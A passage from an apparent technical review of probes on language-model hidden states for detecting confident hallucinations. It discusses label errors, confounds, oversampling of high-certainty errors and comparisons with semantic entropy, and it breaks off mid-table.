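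Published error rates for these benchmarks are scarce. The original paper, *TriviaQA* (2017), reports that the accompanying documents contained the answer for 75 to 80 percent of questions, but this figure doesn't measure the accuracy of the reference answers. *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation* (2023) re-examined questions from both datasets. It excluded those with evidently wrong reference answers and those whose answers change over time, such as who the current US president is, but some factual errors remained.

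*Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026) describes a manual audit of 100 TriviaQA questions against online sources. Three reference answers were wrong, and another five left out acceptable answers. All three wrong references were among the 25 questions whose answers the grader had marked wrong. They made up 12 percent of that group, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 3 to 31 percent. The auditor had not selected these answers for certainty. The share could be higher among self-consistent errors, because a model that has learned the true answer will tend to repeat it.

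The best remedy for wrong labels is probably to check every high-certainty error against an outside source. A person can check 100 to 200 of them in a day or two. The test set should come first, because wrong labels there distort every comparison between detectors.

### Give-aways

Even with perfect labels, a probe can separate errors from correct answers without learning anything about truth if the two groups differ in some simpler way.

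Simhi and colleagues found that CM answers have shorter first tokens across models, datasets, preambles and certainty measures. Hidden states carry information about the tokens in the answer, so a probe could pick up this difference. A possible cause is that a short token like "S" can begin many names and collects probability from all of them, which raises first-token probability even when the model is unsure of the name. But this would not explain why the difference also appears when certainty is measured by semantic entropy.

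It is unclear whether the difference in length would help a probe, because Simhi and colleagues compared certain errors only with uncertain errors, and a probe has to distinguish certain errors from correct answers. One can test this by training a classifier on only the lengths of the first token and the whole answer. If its AUROC is well above 0.5, the training set needs correct answers with lengths similar to those of the certain errors.

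Simhi and colleagues describe the filters as applying only to errors, which may introduce another give-away. After the sixth filter, every remaining error from the instruction-tuned Gemma has bold markers around the answer, while a few correct answers may lack them. A probe could learn that an answer without bold markers is always correct. Applying the same formatting rule to both groups would prevent this.

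A probe can also learn to use certainty itself to tell errors from correct answers. In the self-consistent set built by Tan and colleagues, all 15 samples agree for every error, but the correct answers don't have to meet this requirement. A probe could therefore learn that signs of hesitation mean an answer is correct, although in general they are associated with errors. Known-answer errors probably carry the opposite risk. CM errors exceed T*, but many may still be less certain than the typical correct answer, so a probe could still use some of the hesitation that the selection was supposed to remove. Matching each certain error with a correct answer of about the same certainty fixes both problems.

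The preambles are a smaller concern, because Simhi and colleagues take both the errors and the correct answers from prompts with preambles, so detecting a preamble does not help a probe tell them apart. Their method could also be used to control for subject matter. A model that gets a question wrong after one preamble often gets it right after another, so one could pair a wrong and a right answer to the same question. A probe trained on such pairs could not succeed just by recognising topics on which the model tends to fail.

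### Induced and natural errors

Simhi and colleagues say a main limitation of their work is that their preambles induce the errors they study, while errors in everyday use may have other triggers and properties. They took some steps to make the preambles realistic, finding similar phrases in records of real chatbot conversations and asking four annotators to rate prompts from 1 (very neutral) to 5 (very leading). The preambles averaged 2.56, which is less leading than the 3.60 average for *jailbreak* prompts, written to get around a model's restrictions, but still not especially neutral.

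The story about Alice and Bob is the least natural preamble. It contains deliberate misspellings and explains that half marks are enough to pass. It still caused only slightly more errors than the others. Mistral 7B got 6.4 percent of known TriviaQA questions wrong with this type of prompt, compared with 4.9 percent for a selection of the realistic preambles. Pressure to perform badly therefore does not seem to be the main cause of the errors.

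Another possible cause is that the prompts with preambles contain one solved example, while the knowledge test uses three. Simhi and colleagues tried eight versions of the knowledge test on 1,000 questions, varying the examples, the sampling temperature, and the number and length of answers. On average, two versions' classifications were 92 to 94 percent similar, but only about 80 percent similar when one version had examples and the other had none. Some known-answer errors may therefore come from the missing examples rather than the preamble. A plain prompt with one example would be a useful control. If it caused nearly as many errors, they would be more natural than the word "induced" suggests, since almost any small change to the prompt could produce them.

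*Hallucination as Commitment Failure* adds some evidence using a method that needs no second prompt. The method measures how much probability a model gives to the correct answer, in any wording, when it commits to an answer. In instruction-tuned Qwen and Llama models, the correct answer already had substantial probability in 16 to 47 percent of errors, and this share rose with model size. These errors resemble known-answer errors, but many are probably not errors made with high certainty, because the correct answer should appear in some repeated samples.

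Tan and colleagues collect self-consistent errors with plain prompts, which avoids the problem of artificial triggers. The weakness of these errors is that some are labelled using wrong reference answers. For a detector meant for everyday use, the most suitable training set would probably pair self-consistent errors that have been checked against outside sources with equally consistent correct answers.

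## Training the probe

The designer of a specialised probe makes the same choices as for an ordinary one: which of the model's internal numbers the probe reads, what kind of classifier to fit and what the classifier should predict. The designer also chooses how many of the training errors should be high-certainty errors. When there are only about 70 of these to learn from, all of these choices are riskier than they would be for an ordinary probe.

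### What the probe reads

In *On Large Language Models' Hallucination with Regard to Known Facts*, Jiang, Qi and colleagues (2024) built a classifier for errors a model makes on facts it knows, before anyone had selected such errors for high certainty. They wrote several phrasings of each question in a dataset of simple facts and looked for facts that a model got right under one phrasing and wrong under another. For example, Llama-2-7B-chat completed "The expertise of Isaac Barrow is in the field of" with "mathematics", but responded to "What is Isaac Barrow's professional field? It is" that this was not clear.

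Their classifier uses hidden states indirectly, through curves that show the probability, at each layer, of the token that the model eventually outputs. A technique called the *logit lens* computes these probabilities by taking the step that turns the final hidden state into token probabilities and applying it to the hidden states of earlier layers. The *tuned lens* first passes each hidden state through a transformation trained for that layer. With the tuned lens, correct outputs usually had almost no probability in the early layers and then rose steeply around layer 20 of 32. Wrong outputs tended to have some probability from the start and showed no comparable rise. A support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that looks for the widest gap between two groups, separated the two kinds of curve with 88 percent accuracy when it used both lenses.

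This is only weak evidence that a probe can find errors made with high certainty. Jiang and colleagues sorted about 200 of the errors by hand, and only 109 named a wrong entity. The others were expressions of uncertainty or irrelevant text, which should be easy to distinguish from an answer. The last point on the logit-lens curve is also the model's output probability, so the classifier could have done well partly by detecting uncertainty.

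Later probes mostly read the hidden state of a single token, usually the last one. Attention only brings in information from earlier tokens, so the last token of an answer is the only one whose hidden state can draw on the whole answer. The last generated token may not be part of the answer, however, because Simhi and colleagues let the models generate up to ten tokens, and a base model may finish its answer in two and then start writing another question. They specify the final answer token for one experiment, but only "the last token" for the specialised probe. Anyone who repeats the work should find the end of the answer first, and should check that the chosen token is not a full stop or formatting marker more often in one class than in the other.

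Simhi and colleagues train their probes on the 15th layer of every model. That is almost halfway through Mistral 7B and Llama-3.1-8B, which have 32 layers, but only about a third of the way through Gemma-2-9B, which has 42. Tan and colleagues train a separate probe on every layer and keep the one with the highest AUROC on validation data. Searching is better if there are enough examples. With 20 high-certainty errors and 20 correct answers for validation, and a true AUROC of 0.75, the standard error of the measured AUROC is about 0.08. The best of 32 layers may then score highest by chance, and a fixed layer in the middle of the model is a reasonable alternative. One could also choose the layer using errors of all kinds, which are more plentiful, but the best layer for those may not be the best for high-certainty errors.

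The table summarises the four designs.

| Study | What the classifier reads | Classifier | Errors in the training set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | Probability of the output token at each layer | SVM | Known-answer errors, whatever their certainty |
| Simhi and colleagues | Hidden state of the last token at layer 15 | Logistic regression | Known-answer errors, with CM errors oversampled to 65 percent |
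| Tan and colleagues | Hidden state of the last token at the best layer | Feedforward network | Self-consistent errors only |
| Gao and colleagues | Contributions of individual neurons, averaged over the answer tokens | Sparse logistic regression | Answers to questions that the model got wrong ten times out of ten |

### Linear probes and small networks

Simhi and colleagues train a logistic regression, which is the linear probe described in the background section. Tan and colleagues follow Azaria and Mitchell in using a feedforward network. It passes the hidden state through layers of 256, 128 and 64 units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and replaces negative results with zero. For Llama-3.1-8B, the network has about 1.1 million parameters, compared with about 4,100 for a linear probe.

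A network can learn rules that a linear probe cannot, such as flagging an answer if either of two unrelated warning signs is strong. It can also memorise a small training set more easily. To limit this, Tan and colleagues train for a fixed number of epochs (passes through the training data) and keep the version that did best on validation data. The same validation data is used to choose the layer, so having too little of it makes both choices less reliable. With 70 certain errors a linear probe seems the safer choice, and with several thousand it is worth trying both.

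Tan and colleagues also train a second network on the hidden states of a verifier model. The verifier reads the question and the first model's answer in a single pass, without generating anything, and a probe on its last token produces another error score. The final score is a weighted average:

score = (1 − λ) × (score from the original model) + λ × (score from the verifier)

They try values of λ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05 and keep the one that does best on validation data. For example, if the original model's probe gives "Sydney" a 0.2 chance of being wrong, the verifier's probe gives it 0.9, and λ is 0.5, the combined score is 0.55. The verifier is Qwen2.5-14B in most experiments, and Llama-3.1-70B when Qwen2.5-14B wrote the answers. The verifier may have learned facts that the original model never did, so a gain from adding the second probe is not evidence that the original model's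 hidden states contain a usable signal.

### Predicting correctness or predicting entropy

Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, train on semantic entropy instead of the correct and wrong labels used for the probes above. They sample several answers to each training question, compute the semantic entropy, and split the questions into high-entropy and low-entropy groups. A logistic regression then learns to predict the group from one hidden state. Once trained, it estimates semantic entropy without sampling, which avoids most of the computation needed to measure it directly.

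Training such a probe needs no reference answers, so wrong references and grading mistakes cannot affect it. Kossen and colleagues also found that it carried over to new datasets better than probes trained on correctness. But it shares semantic entropy's weakness on self-consistent errors. "Sydney" and "Portugal" both have zero entropy, so they get the same label, "low". Training lowers the probe's score for both answers and never rewards it for telling them apart, even if their hidden states differ clearly. A perfect probe of this kind would reproduce semantic entropy exactly, so its AUROC on self-consistent errors would be about 0.5 or less.

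A probe trained on correctness can end up similar to an entropy probe if the model made most of the errors in its training set with low certainty. Selecting errors made with high certainty is meant to prevent this.

### A sparse probe on individual neurons

Gao and colleagues start with every neuron in the model's feed-forward networks and let the training discard nearly all of them. Each neuron computes a single number, its activation, and multiplies it by an output vector of its own. The sum of these products over all neurons in the layer is the feed-forward update. For one neuron at one token, Gao and colleagues compute

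contribution = length of (activation × output vector) / length of the whole update

If one neuron adds (3, 0) and another adds (0, 4), the update is (3, 4), which has length 5, and the contributions are 0.6 and 0.8. Contributions need not add up to 1. They also ignore direction, so a neuron gets the same value whether its activation is 2 or −2.

The training data come from TriviaQA, with 1,000 questions that the model answered correctly ten times out of ten and 1,000 that it answered wrongly ten times out of ten. GPT-4o marks the tokens that contain the actual answer, leaving out filler such as "The answer is". Each neuron's contribution is then averaged twice, over the answer tokens and over the remaining tokens, so that each response supplies two lists of numbers. Only the answer tokens of wrong responses get the label 1. Correct answers and all the filler get 0, which discourages the classifier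 from using neurons that are active whenever the model states a fact, or throughout a wrong response. (The printed formula for the labels has the two kinds of answer the wrong way round. The surrounding text gives the version described here.)

The classifier is a logistic regression whose loss includes a penalty on the size of the weights, λ Σ|w|, where λ sets the penalty's strength. A neuron keeps a nonzero weight only if it reduces the prediction error by more than it adds to the penalty, so most weights become exactly zero. Gao and colleagues call the neurons with positive weights *H-Neurons*. They chose λ to maximise the sum of the classifier's detection accuracy on held-out answers and the model's performance on TriviaQA with the H-Neurons suppressed.

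Mistral 7B and Llama-3.1-8B each have about 459,000 feed-forward neurons. The published proportions imply that the trained classifier uses only about 160 of them in Mistral and about nine in Llama.

For the tests, Gao and colleagues sampled one answer per question and used equal numbers of correct and wrong answers, so guessing would score 50 percent. Besides TriviaQA and Natural Questions, they used BioASQ, which has biomedical questions, and NonExist, which has questions about invented things, such as who makes the medicine "volor pri octacap". The table gives accuracy in percent, with the accuracy for the same number of randomly chosen neurons in brackets.

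| Model | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | BioASQ | NonExist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 78.4 (61.7) | 71.5 (56.1) | 75.5 (59.4) | 91.1 (80.9) |
| Mistral-Small-3.1-24B | 81.0 (61.1) | 71.3 (56.8) | 69.5 (52.8) | 86.6 (57.4) |
| Gemma-3-4B | 76.9 (62.0) | 70.7 (59.7) | 71.0 (56.0) | 71.9 (56.9) |
| Gemma-3-27B | 83.6 (65.2) | 68.6 (58.5) | 72.0 (61.8) | 95.9 (58.2) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.1 (56.1) | 63.3 (53.0) | 66.0 (52.9) | 43.1 (50.6) |
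| Llama-3.3-70B | 82.7 (68.4) | 67.2 (58.9) | 74.3 (66.9) | 96.7 (69.6) |

The classifier scored higher with H-Neurons than with random neurons in 23 of the 24 comparisons, usually by 10 points or more. The exception is Llama-3.1-8B on NonExist, where the classifier did worse than guessing. The high scores on NonExist are hard to interpret because the only right response to a question about an invented medicine is to decline to answer, so a classifier can do well by telling refusals from answers.

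The main problem is that the test included errors of every kind, so the classifier's accuracy on high-certainty errors could be much lower than the table suggests. Gao and colleagues also did not train a comparison classifier without the consistency filter, so the results do not show whether the filter helped. Even with the filter, the classifier can probably still use the model's uncertainty as a clue to errors, because ten correct answers to a trivia question nearly always agree with each other, while ten wrong answers may differ.

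### When oversampling can help

Simhi and colleagues keep all the known-answer errors in the training set and increase the proportion of CM errors to 65 percent. They hypothesised that this would improve detection of CM errors and have little effect on overall accuracy. They do not specify whether the 65 percent is a share of the errors or of all training examples. In a training set of 50 correct answers, 40 uncertain errors and 10 CM errors, each CM error would have to appear about 7 times for CM errors to make up 65 percent of the errors. For them to make up 65 percent of all examples, each would have to appear about 17 times, and correct answers would shrink from half of the training set to a fifth. The calculations below assume that the 65 percent is a share of the errors.

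Whether oversampling can work depends on where the certain errors lie in the space of hidden states. In a simplified example, the hidden state is just two numbers, one measuring hesitation and the other measuring some other sign of error. Correct answers are centred on (0, 0), uncertain errors on (2, 0) and certain errors on (0, 1), and each group has a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. Certain errors show no more hesitation than correct answers, but they do show the other sign faintly.

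Suppose the probe simply scores answers along the line from the average correct answer to the average error in its training set. If a share q of the training errors are certain, the average error is at (2(1 − q), q). Dividing by the length of this vector gives the probe's direction:

w = (2(1 − q), q) / L, where L = √(4(1 − q)² + q²)

The average score is 0 for correct answers, q / L for certain errors and 4(1 − q) / L for uncertain errors. The scores in each group still have a standard deviation of 1. If errors in a group score d higher on average than correct answers, the gap between the scores of a random error from that group and a random correct answer has mean d and standard deviation √2. The AUROC is the probability that this gap is positive, which is Φ(d / √2), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

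When q = 0.2, L is 1.61. For high-certainty errors, d is then 0.2 / 1.61 = 0.12 and the AUROC is Φ(0.09) = 0.54. The table gives the results for other mixes. Its last column assumes that a fifth of the errors in actual use are high-certainty.

| Certain errors as a share of training errors | Direction w | AUROC on certain errors | AUROC on uncertain errors | AUROC on all errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
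| 20% | (0.99, 0.12) | 0.54 | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| 65% | (0.73, 0.68) | 0.68 | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| 100% | (0, 1) | 0.76 | 0.50 | 0.55 |

The ordinary probe gives the second sign almost no weight, because uncertain errors are more common and further from the correct answers. Oversampling certain errors increases that weight. The probe then detects certain errors much better and other errors somewhat worse, and its overall AUROC falls slightly, so the last column alone would make oversampling look harmful. Training on certain errors alone, as Tan and colleagues do for their self-consistent set, gives the best result on those errors but leaves this probe unable to detect any others. A semantic entropy probe would score along (1, 0), with an AUROC of 0.5 on certain errors.

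Oversampling helps more if high-certainty errors show even less hesitation than correct answers, which is plausible for self-consistent errors. If these errors are centred at (−0.5, 1), the ordinary probe has an AUROC of 0.40 on them, which is worse than guessing, and oversampling raises it to 0.67. A real logistic regression would learn a somewhat different direction from the one in this simplified calculation, but it would have the same trade-off because it also uses only one direction. A feedforward network can respond to both signs separately, so its trade-off may be smaller.

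Now suppose there is no second sign, and certain errors are less extreme versions of uncertain ones, at (1, 0) instead of (2, 0). The average error is then at (2 − q, 0), so the direction is (1, 0) whatever the mix of certain and uncertain errors. The AUROC stays at 0.76 on certain errors and 0.92 on uncertain ones.

Oversampling still changes the threshold. If the probe flags answers that score above the midpoint between the average correct answer and the average training error, raising q from 20 to 65 percent lowers the threshold from 0.90 to about 0.68. The probe then catches 63 percent of certain errors, up from 54 percent, but it also flags 25 percent of correct answers, up from 18 percent. Lowering the ordinary probe's threshold would have the same effect. The change would improve a metric that counts only the certain errors caught, but it would not improve AUROC.

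Adding copies of high-certainty errors also raises the ratio of errors to correct answers, which makes the probe more likely to flag any answer. In the training set of 100 answers above, correct answers would fall from 50 to 30 percent of the total. Giving low-certainty errors less weight, so that errors as a whole still count for half, avoids this.

When the training set is so small that a linear probe can separate errors from correct answers perfectly, a logistic regression with no penalty on its weights keeps moving towards the direction that leaves the widest gap between the two classes. Copying examples does not change that gap, so oversampling has no effect on the final direction. A strong penalty on the squared weights instead keeps the direction close to the difference between the class averages, where the mix of examples matters most. Simhi and colleagues do not report what penalty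 they used for the specialised probe, so anyone repeating the experiment should try several strengths before concluding whether oversampling works.

Even where copying works, it adds no new information about certain errors. The training set for base Mistral 7B would have to include each certain error about eight times on TriviaQA, where 18 percent of the model's known-answer errors are certain, and about three times on Natural Questions, where 40 percent are. Copying also repeats labelling mistakes, so one correct answer marked wrong would influence the TriviaQA probe as much as eight ordinary training examples.

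## Comparing the specialised probe with ordinary probes and sampling scores

Simhi and colleagues compared a specialised probe directly with an ordinary one and found that oversampling CM errors improved results on those errors by only 1 to 5 percent. Tan and colleagues found a much larger gap on self-consistent errors, but it was between probes and semantic entropy. Their result shows that probes can detect errors that sampling misses, but not that a probe needs special training to do so.

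### The CM-Score comparison

Simhi and colleagues introduced a metric called CM-Score, which is the share of CM errors that a method catches:

CM-Score = CM errors caught / all CM errors

Most of the methods tested catch an error by withholding the answer, though a prompt can also succeed by getting the model to answer correctly. The score has two versions because certainty is measured in three ways. The strict version includes only errors the model makes with high certainty by all three measures, and the loose version, CM-F, includes those it makes with high certainty by at least one. Suppose 40 errors qualify for the loose version, and 10 of them also qualify for the strict one. A probe that flags 28 of the 40, including 6 of the 10, has a loose score of 0.70 and a strict score of 0.60.

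The comparison used the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma-2-9B, on Natural Questions and TriviaQA. It included four kinds of method:

- Prompting. One prompt asks the model to reflect on its answer, and another refers it to examples that do not exist, a trick known as null-shot prompting. Only the instruction-tuned models took part in this test.
- Abstaining when certainty is low. One method looks at how many different answers appear among ten samples, and another at the average negative log-probability of the samples.
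- An ordinary probe, trained without oversampling CM errors.
- The specialised probe described in the previous section.

Prompting had the lowest CM-Score, followed by certainty-based abstention, the ordinary probe and the specialised probe. The certainty-based methods had high accuracy on errors in general but did much worse on CM errors. The ordinary probe did nearly as well on CM errors as on other errors, so there was only a small difference for oversampling to reduce.

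Part of this ranking follows from the definitions. An error counts as CM only if the model's certainty is high, and the certainty-based methods abstain only when certainty is low, so these methods are bound to miss most CM errors. The prompting results are not strictly comparable with the rest, because they are averages over three models instead of six.

Two later studies support the finding that high-certainty errors are hard to remove by other means. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested five defences, including cautious prompts, self-correction and an entropy threshold, against errors whose tokens had an average probability of at least 0.95. When they required each defence to keep at least 97 percent of the correct answers, none removed more than about 8 percent of these errors. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026)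 steered the hidden states of three models towards "unknown". Abstentions rose by 18 to 44 percentage points on errors that varied between samples, but by only 2 to 5 points on errors that the model repeated in at least four of five samples. Neither study tested whether a probe could catch high-certainty errors without flagging correct answers.

Simhi and colleagues describe the 1 to 5 percent gain as an improvement over "existing general-purpose methods", but elsewhere they call the gains slight. The comparison is presumably with the ordinary probe, since the other methods did worse. For base Mistral 7B on TriviaQA, a single preamble leaves only 60 to 75 CM errors for testing, so a gain of five points means catching three or four more errors. The average over six models and many preambles is more reliable, but the same questions recur under different preambles, so it is less reliable than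 it would be if every answer came from a different question.

### What CM-Score leaves out

The CM-Score counts only errors, so a method that withholds every answer gets a perfect score of 1. Simhi and colleagues therefore also measure accuracy on correct answers, the share of correct answers that a method does not withhold. A method that withholds every answer scores 0 on this measure.

The same problem makes the specialised probe's small gain hard to interpret. In one simplified example from the previous section, oversampling only lowered the threshold, and the probe caught 63 percent of certain errors instead of 54 while flagging more correct answers. That is a nine-point gain in CM-Score, more than Simhi and colleagues found, although the probe had learned nothing new. They do not compare the two probes at the same false-alarm rate or report either probe's AUROC, so a shift in the threshold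 could account for some or all of the improvement.

A small increase in false alarms would matter a great deal in practice. After a realistic preamble, Llama-3.1-8B wrongly answers about 5 percent of the TriviaQA questions it knows, or one error for about every 18 correct answers. Suppose it makes a fifth of those errors with high certainty. A sample of 1,800 correct answers and 100 errors would then include 20 high-certainty errors, and a five-point gain in CM-Score would catch one more of them. If accuracy on correct answers fell by one point, the probe would also flag 18 more correct answers.

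### Probes and semantic entropy on self-consistent errors

Tan and colleagues used AUROC, which does not depend on a threshold. They trained one probe on each of their two matched sets, the first with self-consistent errors and the second with "inconsistent" errors, which varied between samples. They tested each probe on new errors of the same kind. They also tested semantic entropy and P(True), the probability a model gives to "True" when asked whether its own answer is correct.

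| Model and dataset | Semantic entropy, self-consistent | P(True), self-consistent | Probe, self-consistent | Semantic entropy, inconsistent | Probe, inconsistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, SciQ | 0.46 | 0.63 | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, TriviaQA | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, SciQ | 0.48 | 0.62 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, TriviaQA | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
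| Qwen2.5-14B, SciQ | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, TriviaQA | 0.44 | 0.71 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| Mistral-12B, SciQ | 0.36 | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| Mistral-12B, TriviaQA | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

On inconsistent errors, probes and semantic entropy perform about equally well, and semantic entropy is slightly ahead in two of the eight cases. On self-consistent errors, the probe leads by 0.20 to 0.42. Nearly all of the probe's advantage therefore comes from self-consistent errors, which sampling cannot detect.

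However, semantic entropy is a weak baseline here. P(True) beats it on self-consistent errors in seven of the eight cases, and needs no training data and only one extra pass through the model, so a new probe should have to beat P(True) as well. The specialised probe is still a clear improvement, leading the best method that needs no training (P(True), semantic entropy or the average token probability) by between 0.07 and 0.21.

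Semantic entropy falls below 0.5 because Tan and colleagues required agreement between samples only for the errors. Suppose all the errors have zero entropy, and so does a share u of the correct answers. Each error then ties with those correct answers and ranks below the rest, so

AUROC = u / 2

If all the errors had zero entropy, the score could not exceed 0.5. A score of 0.45 would then mean that 90 percent of the correct answers were unanimous, and the 0.36 for Mistral-12B on SciQ would mean about 73 percent were. The two scores above 0.5 are possible only if some of the errors had entropy above zero. That could happen if the ten samples used for the score were separate from the 15 used to select the errors.

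The one-sided filter could also help the probe, which might learn that signs of hesitation mean an answer is correct. For a rough idea of how much this could help, consider a detector that treats low entropy as a sign of error. Its AUROC would be one minus the table's figure for semantic entropy. That gives 0.64 for Mistral-12B on SciQ and at most 0.56 in the other seven cases. The probes score well above this, so they probably use other information too, although a hidden state may reveal hesitation more precisely than ten samples do. Requiring the correct answers to be unanimous as well would show whether the filter helps the probe.

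The probes do worse on self-consistent errors than on inconsistent ones, by 0.06 to 0.14. Tan and colleagues conclude that a model's own hidden states may not contain enough information to detect self-consistent errors. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) goes further and treats confident hallucinations as evidence that the information is often missing from hidden states altogether. An AUROC of 0.80 is compatible with a weaker version of that view. If the scores of errors and correct answers both follow normal distributions with the same spread, a probe with an AUROC of 0.80 catches slightly less than half of the errors when it flags 10 percent of correct answers, and one with an AUROC of 0.92 catches about three quarters.

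Wrong labels could also lower the scores. If a share m of the labelled errors are really correct answers, a detector with a true AUROC of A will appear to have an AUROC of (1 − m)A + 0.5m. Mislabelling alone would explain the gap between the two kinds of error only if 16 to 32 percent of the self-consistent errors were mislabelled. That seems high, but mislabelling probably explains part of the gap.

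### Newer comparisons of probes and sampling

Results from 2026 agree that semantic entropy fails on confident errors, but they disagree about which method is better overall.

*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) uses TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often answer with popular misconceptions. Models tend to repeat these misconceptions confidently, so the dataset contains many certain errors without any special selection. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.58, while probes had AUROCs of 0.77 to 0.92. Average entropy was only slightly higher for wrong answers (0.115) than for correct ones (0.060).

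Some experiments exaggerate the advantage of probes because the dataset supplies the answers. Aiersilan (2026), in *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs*, reports AUROCs of 0.90 to 1.00 for probes and no more than 0.54 for sampling methods. Most questions came with one true and one false answer. The probe read the hidden state for each answer, while the sampling methods generated new answers from the question alone. So if the question is about the capital of Australia, the sampling score is the same for "Canberra" and "Sydney", apart from random variation. Aiersilan attributes the result to this set-up rather than to a weakness of sampling. Tan and colleagues avoid the problem because their models generated the answers.

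Studies differ on whether ordinary probes or sampling scores are better at detecting errors of all kinds. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 detectors on 17 datasets. On question answering, a probe based on Azaria and Mitchell's design had an average AUROC of 0.74 to 0.81 across four Llama and Qwen3 models, compared with 0.59 to 0.66 for semantic entropy. But *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) found semantic entropy ahead of two probes on BioASQ (0.76 compared with 0.72 for each probe) and on a set of medical questions (0.70 compared with 0.61 and 0.66).

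Differences in implementation probably explain some of this disagreement. Li and colleagues drew only five samples per question, and their version of semantic entropy scored lower on question answering than perplexity, a simple measure based on the token probabilities of a single answer. They also found that methods that used hidden states were not reliably better than methods that used only probabilities. The two groups had nearly equal average scores for two of the models, because some of the hidden-state methods worked badly.

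The share of certain errors in the test set should also matter. Huang and colleagues compared base and instruction-tuned versions of five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The instruction-tuned versions made 10 to 35 times as many errors with an average token probability of at least 0.95, and 68 percent of these errors stayed the same in every repeated sample. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.78 for the base models and 0.51 for the instruction-tuned ones. The second figure is surprisingly low, since semantic entropy scored 0.82 or more on inconsistent errors from the instruction-tuned Llama and Qwen models that Tan and colleagues tested. It would make sense if most of the errors in Huang and colleagues' test were certain ones. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* gives a reason to expect more such test sets. As models learn to say when they are unsure, the errors that remain are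 mostly confident ones.

Several studies extend the comparison to step-by-step reasoning. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) tested nine models with up to 72 billion parameters. On 200 problems, a probe had an AUROC of 0.95, compared with 0.82 for agreement among five samples. The probe scored 0.98 on a model with 72 billion parameters and 0.85 on a 7-billion-parameter version of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, but only 0.67 on another 7-billion-parameter model and 0.76 on a 14-billion-parameter model.

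Much of this success may come from recognising hard problems. When the same study compared correct and wrong solutions to a single problem, the probe's average scores differed by 0.55 to 0.83 standard deviations. If the scores are normally distributed, that corresponds to an AUROC of only 0.65 to 0.72. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) similarly found that, early in the reasoning, hidden states added little to a baseline that included question difficulty when comparing answers to different questions, though they could still separate two answers to the same question.

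A baseline classifier that uses only features of the text can also perform almost as well as a probe. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026), probes on models with 4 and 8 billion parameters had an AUROC of 0.81, compared with 0.78 and 0.77 for the text classifier. Adding the probe's score to the text classifier still raised the AUROC by about 0.04.

These studies test whether probes can beat sampling scores on larger models than Simhi and colleagues used. None of them trained a probe on errors selected for high certainty, so they don't show whether oversampling such errors helps.

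### When most of the samples are wrong

Orgad and colleagues ran two experiments that show how well an ordinary probe recognises errors that a model repeats. In the first, they sampled 30 answers to each TriviaQA question and trained probes to recognise different patterns of answers from the hidden states of the greedy answer. Across four Mistral and Llama models, the AUROC was 0.59 to 0.67 for questions where the model gave the same wrong answer at least half the time, and 0.84 to 0.90 for questions with more than ten different answers.

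Repeated mistakes were easier to identify on other tasks than on TriviaQA. The AUROC was 0.69 to 0.91 on arithmetic problems and 0.79 to 0.90 on Winobias, which tests whether a model can work out whom a pronoun refers to. Winobias offers only two plausible answers, so most wrong answers are bound to be repeated, and recognising a repeated mistake is nearly the same as recognising any mistake. The low scores on TriviaQA may therefore be due more to the trivia questions than to repeated errors in general.

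In their second experiment, Orgad and colleagues used an ordinary error-detection probe to choose among the 30 answers. The most interesting questions are those where the model gave one wrong answer at least half the time but gave the correct answer at least once. Asked which town in southeast Wales became a World Heritage Site in 2000, Mistral-7B-Instruct answered "Caerleon" 29 times and "Blaenavon" once. The probe chose the correct answer, "Blaenavon". The table shows the percentage of such TriviaQA questions for which each selection method chose the correct answer.

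| Model | Greedy answer | Random sample | Most common answer | Probe's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 3 | 20 | 0 | 27 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 11 | 15 | 0 | 53 |
| Llama-3-8B | 6 | 18 | 0 | 35 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 12 | 22 | 0 | 43 |

The most common answer is always wrong here because of how Orgad and colleagues selected the questions. The random baseline is also easy to beat. When there are only two different answers, as with Caerleon and Blaenavon, choosing between them with a coin toss would be right half the time, while a random sample would be right once in 30. Always picking the rarest answer would also do well on such questions, without any information about which answer is true. A better baseline would choose at random among the different answers, ignoring how often each occurred.

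Choosing answers with the probe can also lower accuracy. On questions that Mistral-7B-Instruct usually answered correctly, the most common answer was right 99 percent of the time, compared with 89 percent for the probe's choice. Over all TriviaQA questions, choosing with the probe raised this model's accuracy from 63 to 71 percent but lowered the base model's from 63 to 62 percent.

Even so, the improvement in the instruction-tuned models suggests that an ordinary probe can sometimes identify the correct answer even when a large majority of the samples are wrong. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result for a task with competing variables. When the model gave the wrong value, a linear probe on the last layer recovered the correct one 74 percent of the time, compared with 2 percent by chance.

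This evidence does not extend to self-consistent errors as Tan and colleagues define them. If every sample is "Sydney", there is no "Canberra" for the probe to choose. Detecting the error then requires comparing "Sydney" with answers to other questions, which is harder than choosing between two answers to the same question.

### The missing experiment

The results of Tan and colleagues fill only two cells of the table needed to find out whether specialised training helps.

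| Errors in the training set | AUROC on self-consistent errors | AUROC on inconsistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Self-consistent only | 0.75–0.86 | Not reported |
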